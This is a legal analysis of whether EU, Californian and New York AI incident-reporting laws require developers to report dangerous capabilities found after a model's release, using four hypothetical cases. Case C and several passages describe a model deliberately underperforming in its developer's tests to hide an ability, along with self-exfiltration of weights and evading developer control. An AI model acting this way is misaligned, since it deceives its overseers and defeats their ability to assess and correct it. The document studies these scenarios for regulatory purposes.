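# Whether AI incident laws cover dangerous capabilities discovered after a model's release

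## The legal question, the three laws and four test cases

AI incident laws require AI developers to notify a public authority of certain events involving their models. The European Union, California and New York have each enacted such rules for the most capable general models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. The EU's rules are part of the AI Act, its general regulation on AI. California's are in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's are in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).

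Incidents are usually reported after something has gone wrong, but important news about an AI model can come earlier. A capability finding is new evidence that a model already released to the public can do something dangerous, though it is not known to have caused any harm yet. Whether a developer must report a capability finding as an incident depends on the wording of each statute.

The state legislatures clearly had capabilities in mind. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe prompt incident reports as a way for government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in models and may threaten the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's rewritten text, repeats the passage with small changes. But these findings explain the laws' purpose and create no duty. Both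 states require reports of a "critical safety incident", a term with four alternative meanings, and the discovery of a capability has to fit one of them.

### Capability, risk, event and harm

An incident law can attach a duty to a capability, a risk, an event or a harm, and these are easy to confuse.

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it ever does it. For example, a model may be able to break into the control systems of an electricity grid without human help, and months may pass before anybody discovers this ability.

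Two models with the same capability can pose very different risks. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability of an attack on the grid depends not only on the model's capability but also on who can access the model, which safeguards are in place and how well the grid's operator defends it.

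An event is something that happens at a particular time, such as an attacker using the model to attack the power grid or a thief copying the model's weights. Harm is any damage that follows, such as a blackout or deaths in a hospital that loses power. If the operator cuts the attacker off in time, there is an event but no harm.

A capability finding fits awkwardly into this scheme. It involves no harm, and no event apart from the discovery itself. Strictly speaking it does not even raise the risk, since the model was just as able to attack the grid the day before. What changes is people's knowledge, and with it the estimate of the risk that a careful developer could defend. (Publishing the finding may raise the actual risk too, because attackers can read it.)

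The three laws impose duties with different triggers. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of several listed harms, while other duties in the Act depend on risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain publicly how they test for dangerous capabilities, a duty separate from incident reporting. A discovered capability can therefore be very important under one provision of a law and irrelevant under another.

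### How a capability comes to light after release

People may discover new things that a model can do after its release, even if the developer never changes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Performance also depends on how users phrase a request, which tools they connect to the model (such as a web browser or a program that runs code) and how much computation they let it use for an answer. And a better evaluation can reveal an ability that the original tests missed.

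Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, more computation and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, does change the model's weights, but evaluators can do it on a copy, for instance to see what the model would do if it had not learned to refuse dangerous requests.

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a documented example from software security. Heelan used o3, which OpenAI had released the month before, to search for flaws in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. Heelan accessed the model through its ordinary programming interface, without any added tools, and submitted roughly 12,000 lines of code 100 times. Only one run identified a flaw that Heelan already knew about, but another described a serious new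 flaw. The discovery helped defenders and was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a verdict on a model can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A tester who ran the prompt once would very probably have concluded that o3 could not find such flaws.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Cheaper computation lets users make more attempts, so it can make a rare success dependable, provided that they can tell the success from the failures.

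The EU rules account for some of this. *Recital 110* in the AI Act's preamble (Future of Life Institute edition) recognises that large-scale risks from general-purpose models can arise at any point in a model's life and depend partly on its access to tools. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance with their duties, is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it must build safety margins into their decisions about acceptable risk. The margins must allow for capabilities that emerge after an assessment and for "under-elicitation", which occurs when tests bring out less than the model can do.

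### Who the three laws cover, and from when

| | EU AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 computing operations in training), with further duties for "large" ones (over $500 million in annual revenue) | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
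| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU category covers more models than the state laws do. Sayssa (2025) explains in *Systemic risk* that the AI Act presumes a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers extend to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

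EU law has required providers to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. During the first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with companies, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, it has also been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The Future of Life Institute notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline matters here because people have had more time to find new capabilities in these models.

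In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act. The changes, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not alter the definitions of risk, serious incident and systemic risk. They also do not alter Article 55, which contains the main duties for providers of the most capable models.

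In the two states, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. But the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained such a model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these clauses for failing to do so.

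California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the New York Law Journal (2025) gave January 2026 as its effective date. New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which defined reportable events more broadly, and then replaced it before it took effect. The state's governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the new office, DIGIT, had opened registration for large developers.

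Other American laws may change this analysis. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law with its own incident reporting rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would override state rules on incident reporting. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override.

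### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Each side of the Atlantic has its own term for the dangers that justify these laws, and the two terms cover different ground.

The EU uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. It counts "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs.

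The definition is harder to apply to an old model because it refers to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the technology improves. A model released in 2025 may fall well behind the most advanced models and remain just as able to help with a weapon. Article 3 does not specify the date for the comparison.

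California and New York use "catastrophic risk" and define it in identical terms. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Neither law explains "foreseeable" or "material". The damage must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

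- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some large harms. If a model helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each in unconnected schemes, the losses would total $2 billion but would not come from a single incident. If human hackers used a model but directed every step of their attack, the attack would not meet the condition about oversight, however much damage it caused. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

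Both states also exclude certain risks. The exclusion that matters most for capability findings covers information that a model outputs if the public can already find it, "in a substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general model trained on broad data). A model's answer can therefore fall outside the definition if the same recipe is in a published paper, but not if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot. The clause covers only information, so it has no obvious bearing on a model that carries out an attack itself. It is less certain how the clause applies when a model's help goes beyond any single document. If a model gathers steps from twenty papers, puts them in order and works out why a user's attempt failed, it is unclear from the text whether those papers amount to a "substantially similar form". The remaining exclusions are for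 lawful activity of the federal government, and for harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not contribute materially.

### Four test cases

This report compares the laws by applying them to the same four hypothetical cases. In each case, the original developer is a large frontier developer, its model is in the EU's systemic-risk category, and the model is available in the EU, California and New York. The RAISE Act is in force. Nobody has been killed or injured, no property has been damaged, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to misuse the dangerous capability.

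**Case A.** Researchers with no connection to the developer show that a released model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They use the model as any customer could, and they build nothing. The developer learns of the result when the researchers write to it. Nobody has yet established how much of the help a determined reader could have found in published papers.

**Case B.** Months after release, the developer's staff run a new evaluation and find that the model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Nobody outside the company knows about the finding. The attack takes place on an isolated test network, so it reaches no real system, but on a real target it could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

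In **Case C**, records of customers' everyday work with a released model reveal a dangerous ability that the model had hidden from its developer, for example by deliberately doing badly in the developer's tests. The evidence does not come from an experiment designed to provoke deception.

**Case D.** A developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Another company fine-tunes it at small expense, and the derivative model shows a dangerous capability that the original did not show in testing. It is unclear whether the fine-tuning added the capability or brought out one the original already had. The original developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

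## The harm requirement in the EU definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act sets two conditions for a serious incident. There must be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and it must be one that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
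- a breach of obligations under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A capability finding can arguably satisfy the first half of this definition. It fails at "leads to", because nothing on the list has happened.

### How the Commission reads the definition

The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". The fullest official explanation of both words is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers a related duty. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission expressly left general-purpose models out of the draft, as the law firm Latham & Watkins also noted. But both duties use the term "serious incident", so the draft is still a useful clue.

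The Commission published this draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). At the end of May 2026, its website still had no final version. The main obligations for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 at the earliest, under the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

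The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction occurs when a function does not work as intended, or when the system performs worse than the provider's technical documentation states. The Commission does not strictly separate the two, and its examples are fairly mild: misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

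Some capability findings would fit these descriptions. If a developer documents that a model refuses to help with weapons, and researchers get past the refusals, the model is not performing as documented. An ability that nobody anticipated might count as unexpected behaviour, at least once the model displays it. But the Act requires a report only if a malfunction leads to one of the listed outcomes.

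The Commission proposes a familiar legal test for the causal link between a malfunction and a harm, which is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the malfunction. The link can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers. The system's error still counts as a cause, even though the doctor made the decision. By the same logic, a model could indirectly cause a death by giving instructions to a criminal who follows them. The Commission would limit causation to intended uses and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but criminal misuse of a general-purpose model is often easy to foresee. The word "indirectly" therefore extends the definition to harms several steps away from the model, but a harm must still occur.

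The draft also covers malfunctions that are "likely to be causal". This phrase applies when harm has already occurred but the system's role in it may be uncertain. For example, if a patient dies and the provider thinks it reasonably likely that its software contributed, the provider must report the death without waiting for proof. The phrase does not cover harm that is likely but has not yet occurred, even if everybody understands what the model could do.

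Some of the outcomes have low thresholds. The Commission would count a temporary impairment, a hospital stay or an operation to prevent lasting injury as serious harm to health. The standard for disruption of infrastructure is much stricter. The disruption must be irreversible, as when a power substation would take years to replace. Potential harm is relevant here, because a disruption can be serious if it "might result in an imminent threat to life", but the disruption itself must have occurred.

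A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights is the outcome closest to a capability finding, because it is a legal wrong and needs no physical injury. A lawyer could argue that a company breaches the AI Act if it keeps a dangerous model on the market without adequate safeguards, and that the Act is partly meant to protect fundamental rights. That argument is too broad, because it would make almost any breach of the Act a serious incident. The Commission also reads this outcome narrowly, saying that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale should be reportable.

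### A definition for systems and a duty for model providers

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must do so without undue delay, reporting to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

This duty does not quite match the definition, because Article 3(49) refers to the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when a company adds something like a user interface. The model's developer may have no connection with the company that built the system involved in an accident.

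The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". For models, it refers readers to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). There, the AI Office considers a serious incident to be any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49), so the harm requirement still applies.

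The AI Office says in the guidelines that the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Someone can steal a model's weights without having hurt anyone yet, so the AI Office does not appear to require a listed harm for this one category.

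None of this binds providers or courts. The European Commission will enforce the Act on the basis of the guidelines, but it notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could reject the substitution and decide that "serious incident" has an independent meaning in Article 55. A capability finding would then be somewhat more likely to count as one, but calling a laboratory discovery an "incident" would still be odd, and the Court would probably look to Article 3(49) for guidance anyway.

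The Act's preamble supports the narrow reading. Recital 115 describes a case in which, despite a provider's efforts to prevent risks, "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". In this description, an incident is the result of failed prevention. The mention of development does widen the duty, since an accident inside a laboratory could count even if no customer was involved.

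The July 2026 amendment changed who receives some reports about systems, but not reports about models. Under the new Article 75(1a), as adopted, a provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to that office instead of a national authority. This can apply to a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The duty to report still arises only if there is a serious incident.

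### The words that disappeared after 2021

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident more broadly, in Article 3(44), as any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" a listed harm. The final text omits "might have led or might lead".

The longer wording closely resembles the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which manufacturers report incidents that "might have led or might lead" to a patient's death or serious deterioration in health. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity likewise treats an incident as significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. The AI Act's own definition of a "widespread infringement", in Article 3(61), includes conduct that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests. EU legislators evidently know how to include harm that has not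 happened yet, but they left the longer wording out of the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), even though it was available to them.

The deletion strongly suggests, but does not prove, that lawmakers decided against requiring reports of merely possible harm. The 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose models, so the wording was originally written with systems such as medical software in mind. The final Act does not explain the deletion. The Court of Justice normally starts from a law's wording, context and purpose, and uses drafting history as supporting evidence.

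The old wording would not have settled the question either, because it still required an "incident" that might lead to harm. A developer could have argued that finding a dangerous capability in a model is not an incident.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice report

Commitment 9 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a procedure for meeting the duty in Article 55(1)(c). Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to look for information about serious incidents in sources such as police reports, social media and research papers. They also agree to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report such information.

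Measure 9.3 sorts incidents into four groups, each with its own reporting deadline:

- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights;
- deaths;
- serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Apart from cybersecurity breaches, these are the outcomes in Article 3(49). A signatory must report if its model's involvement led to one of them, or if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. As in the draft guidance, the suspicion is about whether the model contributed to an outcome that has already occurred.

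It is unclear whether a cybersecurity breach must lead to a listed harm to count as a serious incident. Under the Code's glossary, a definition in Article 3 of the AI Act prevails over any competing interpretation of the same term. Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a strict reading of the glossary would seem to limit the category to those that lead to a listed harm. But signatories also accept that the safety chapter must be interpreted in accordance with the AI Office's guidance, which includes breaches without requiring such harm. It is also unclear whether the glossary rule applies here at all, given the Commission's view that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for systems. A signatory that relied on the glossary to avoid reporting a theft of its model's weights would be taking a considerable risk. The glossary rule is less ambiguous for a capability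 finding, because the Article 3(49) definition requires harm and no guidance from the AI Office adds capabilities to the list.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Its fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists what providers must supply: the incident's start and end dates, the resulting harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any actions it recommends to authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring the model after release.

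A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before it causes harm would struggle to complete this template. It could name the model and describe its evidence, but it would have no harm, victim or chain of events to report. Providers may record that information is missing, though this option makes more sense when they do not yet know who was hurt than when nobody was. A template cannot change the scope of a legal duty, but this one shows that the Commission expects reports of events that led to harm.

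Commitment 9 does affect capability findings in another way, because signatories need processes to track and document relevant information before a serious incident occurs. The AI Office explains in the Code's preamble that the information may be scattered or lost if companies wait until afterwards to gather it. A prudent company would therefore record a serious capability finding. The record would stay in the company's own files, but if someone used the capability to kill people a year later, the finding would belong in the company's account of the root cause.

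### The argument for including capability findings

No official EU document treats the discovery of a dangerous capability as a serious incident. But a lawyer could make a respectable argument that it is one, based on the purpose of the reporting duty, Recital 110, the words "malfunctioning" and "indirectly" in the definition, and the AI Office's treatment of cybersecurity.

The argument from purpose is that reports should warn authorities while they can still act, and that a report of a biological weapons capability comes too late if somebody has already died. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" for high-risk systems. Signatories of the Code also accept that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI develops so fast.

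EU courts consider a law's purpose, but they use it to choose between meanings that the words can bear. The Code's clause on purposive interpretation concerns its own commitments, and a voluntary code cannot change the Act's meaning. Incident reports can also provide early warning after some harm has occurred, because reports of the first few accidents can reveal a pattern and prevent many more. Most incident reporting works this way. Article 55 separately requires providers to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks, so a narrow reading of "serious incident" does not leave dangerous capabilities unregulated.

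Recital 110 explains the systemic risks that Article 55 addresses, and describes them as including "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in relation to major accidents and public health. This may not be enough to make foreseeable effects count as incidents, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes them but its definition of a serious incident, in the same article, does not. The difference suggests that a provider must manage foreseeable harm as a risk but report only actual harm as an incident.

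The argument that a newly discovered capability counts as a serious incident is strongest when it relies on the word "malfunctioning". A model that gives weapons advice its developer meant to block is not working as intended, and the Commission's phrase "unexpected system behaviour" is very broad. Some findings are harder to describe as malfunctions. A model that attacks a test network because an evaluator told it to is doing what the evaluator asked, and only its skill is surprising. Even a clear malfunction meets only the first half of the definition, which also requires that the malfunction lead to harm.

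The phrase "indirectly leads to" can be read as describing a tendency. In everyday English, "smoking leads to cancer" is true even though many smokers never develop it. In this sense, a model that helps novices make weapons might count as leading to deaths before anyone has died. The drafting history weakens this reading. If "leads to" already covered tendencies, the words "might lead to" in the 2021 proposal would have added little, and there would have been little reason to remove them. The Commission's causal test also applies to a harm in its concrete form, which a tendency doesn't have.

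The AI Office has already gone beyond the list in Article 3(49) by treating cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, as serious incidents. The European Commission justifies this by the "possible implications" of such breaches for two other duties in Article 55, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and the duty to protect the model against theft. A newly discovered capability may have even larger implications for the assessment of systemic risks, so the same reasoning seems to support including capability findings.

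This point is strong, but it mainly shows that the AI Office could have gone further. Its guidelines add cybersecurity breaches but otherwise follow the Act's list. A breach is also an event, with a date and usually an intruder, so it fits the word "incident" better than a discovery does. The AI Office could revise its guidelines to include capability findings, but it would then have to defend the change in court against companies facing fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies would argue that the law must tell them clearly what to report, and under the current text they would probably win.

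### Capabilities and near misses

The Code also uses a broader term, "near miss", which the AI Office defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." This definition doesn't require harm, and "situation" is loose enough that it might well cover a dangerous model that anybody can use.

The rest of the definition fits a dangerous capability less well. "Could have, but ultimately did not" describes an episode that is over, for example when an attacker uses the model against a power grid and the operator disconnects the attacker in time. As long as a model with a dangerous capability remains available, we can say only that the incident has not happened so far, not that it "ultimately did not" materialise. If a capability alone were enough, every dangerous model would be a continuous near miss from the day of its release, and the term would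 no longer identify specific events.

Measure 1.3 of the Code supports the same reading. It lists grounds on which a signatory should review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. Serious incidents and near misses are one ground, and a model that has developed "materially changed capabilities" is an example under another. The two grounds could overlap, but the drafters evidently did not think mentioning near misses was enough to cover capabilities.

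A developer might still treat a finding as a near miss out of caution, but this would change little because signatories do not have to report near misses on their own. Measure 9.2 gives near-miss data as an example of a pattern that a company should include in a serious incident report if it can reasonably assume a connection with the incident. Without a serious incident, there is no such report. Signatories must also consider near misses when they identify a model's systemic risks, but that is part of their risk assessment. The European Commission's filing instructions list the Model Reports that contain these assessments separately from serious incident reports.

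### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, outside researchers show that a released model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. This is probably a malfunction if the developer had documented that the model would refuse, and it may be one even without that documentation if the behaviour was unexpected. But the developer has no serious incident to report, because nobody has fallen ill and the researchers built nothing. It is not a near miss either, because no attack was under way that might have succeeded. How much of the information was already in published papers is unknown, but it doesn't affect this result. If the developer has signed the Code, its staff should be watching for research of this kind, and they would be wise to keep the researchers' letter on file.

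Case B, in which the developer's own staff find that a model can carry out a major cyberattack, fits neither wording of the cybersecurity category. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally means attacks on the developer's own model and computers. Measure 9.3 covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, so it can more easily include an attack by the model on somebody else. But in Case B the developer authorised the attack, the target was its own isolated network and no one's security was breached. The isolation also rules out a near miss, because the attack could not have reached a real system. The answer could be different if the network turned out to be connected to the internet, as happened in some tests in 2026.

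Case C has the clearest malfunction. Records of customers' everyday work show that a model hid a dangerous ability from its developer by doing badly in tests. The Code's glossary includes this behaviour in its definition of deception, and few developers would describe it as performance "as intended". However, it led to none of the listed outcomes, and it is not a cybersecurity breach unless the model also accessed something without permission. Because the evidence comes from real use, the developer should search the records for near misses, where the model nearly caused harm, but it would not have to report those separately either. The finding does undermine the tests behind the developer's Model Report, which the developer must keep up to date whether or not harm occurs.

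## EU duties and powers that depend on risk, not harm

Article 55 also contains two duties that apply before anything has gone wrong. Point (1)(a), as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Point (1)(b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from a model's development, release or use. This second duty doesn't depend on harm, since the risks need only be possible, and it continues after release because it covers a model's use.

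Discovering a dangerous capability matters under both points because it gives the provider reason to think its earlier assessment was wrong. The provider then has to correct the assessment and, if necessary, reduce the risk. But neither point requires it to tell anyone. Within Article 55, only point (1)(c), on serious incidents, mentions reporting to the AI Office. Under these provisions alone, a provider could discover a dangerous capability and fix the problem without reporting it. Whether the AI Office learns of the finding depends on the Code of Practice, for companies that have signed it, and on the questions the Office chooses to ask.

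### How a finding reaches the Model Report

Signatories of the AI Office's Code must give the Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2). If new evidence undermines this justification, the signatory must update the report, so the Office can learn of a capability finding even if no incident has occurred.

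The process starts with monitoring under Measure 3.5, where signatories gather information about a model's capabilities for as long as they offer it. They can largely choose their own methods, such as user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, or analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

Measure 3.5 is firmer on access for independent evaluators. Unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The second version is useful because a model's refusals can hide what it can do. Signatories may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the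 risk.

Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to keep testing their models, with "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an increase in the computation available to users. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so they may well miss a capability that takes effort to elicit.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Reasonable grounds are less than proof, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. It is harder to say whether a finding materially undermines the justification, because that depends on how the company justified the release.

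If the company argued that its model was too weak to be dangerous, a finding that moved the model into a higher risk tier would almost certainly be material. The Code requires capability-based tiers for each of the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. A finding within the same tier might not be material, and the company could add that its safety margin already allowed for under-elicitation. A margin meant to make assessments more cautious can therefore also give companies a reason not to reopen them.

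The company might instead have conceded that its model could be dangerous and relied on safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons. Evidence of the capability would then undermine the company's argument only if it also showed that ordinary customers can get past the filters. Case A should therefore lead to an update under either approach, because the researchers got expert-level help with a biological weapon using only the access any customer has.

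Measure 7.2 limits how much of this a company can decide after the fact. The company's Model Report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and if one of them occurs, the company has grounds for an update. A condition such as "if the model can break into a corporate network without help" leaves the company much less room for interpretation than "if capabilities increase significantly", although the AI Office receives the report and can object to vague wording before any finding exists.

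### Old abilities and the words "have changed"

One of the example grounds for an update in Measure 7.6 is that a model's capabilities "have changed or will change materially", for instance through further training, new tools or more computation. This ground does not clearly cover an ability that the model has had since its release but that was discovered later. A company could argue that only its knowledge has changed and that it has nothing to update.

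This argument fails in some cases. If falling prices let customers run the same prompt a hundred times, as Heelan did, then what they can do with the model has changed, even with the same weights. But if the developer's staff only wrote a better test, the argument fits the wording of this example quite well.

Another example on the list closes most of the gap by covering developments that undermine earlier evaluations, improve evaluation methods or otherwise "suggest that the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate". A better evaluation method doesn't change the model, so this example must include changes in what people know. Case C fits it especially well, because when a model deliberately does badly in tests, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

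The better reading is that a capability finding can require an update however long the model has had the ability. A company might still object that a result from its own laboratory is not a "development", but this defence would be weak. The items on the list are only examples, and the test concerns the justification for accepting the risks, which an old ability can undermine as thoroughly as a new one. Under Measure 7.6, companies are also expected to discover grounds for an update during their own continuous risk assessment.

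### The new assessment and the decision to keep offering the model

The grounds that require an updated report also require a new full risk assessment, under Measure 1.2. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate.

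Four risks are always on the agenda:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model, which may result from deception;
- large-scale manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Cases A, B and C each involve one of the first three, so a signatory would have to assess the relevant risk.

Evaluations in a full assessment are much more demanding than the lighter-touch ones. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and must guard against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). Independent evaluators must normally take part too. Under the AI Office's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a full reassessment could easily take more than a month.

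The company must then decide whether to keep offering the model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the risks and, "as necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The words "as necessary" probably allow a company to keep the model available with a new filter that it considers sufficient, although a strict reading of the Measure would require it to suspend a model already on sale until the risks are acceptable again.

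The company also chooses its own level of acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes this in a commentary on the Code, but argues that companies cannot adjust the level to suit a particular release because they must define their criteria in advance. This safeguard is weaker after release, because a company that dislikes the result of a reassessment could revise the criteria in its Framework for managing systemic risks. But it would have to send the AI Office the revised Framework, with a changelog explaining how and why it had changed.

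A finding about one model can also affect others. Signatories may do less work on a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If a capability finding gives reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, that model can no longer serve as a reference. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped.

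### How long the AI Office may have to wait

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must send the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days after the update is "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The company must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, but the Code sets no maximum for that period.

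The rule is stricter when a company deliberately changes a model. If the change requires an update, the company must finish the assessment and the report before it offers the changed model. This rule cannot apply to a capability that users already have, but the Code could have set a deadline for an initial warning, as it does for serious incidents. Companies must file an initial report on those within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

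An updated report to the Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, the method of elicitation, and a changelog explaining the reasons for the update. It will also include the company's new justification for keeping the model on the market, or its account of what it did instead.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even without a new finding. Three exceptions weaken this backstop:

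- the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every identified systemic risk.

The word "changed" is a bigger problem here, because no companion clause refers to inaccurate assessments. A company could claim the first exception for an old ability it had only just discovered. But the exceptions apply only to the six-monthly update, so the company would still have to provide an update if the finding materially undermined its justification. The six-monthly schedule also stops applying to older models once they are no longer among the company's most capable.

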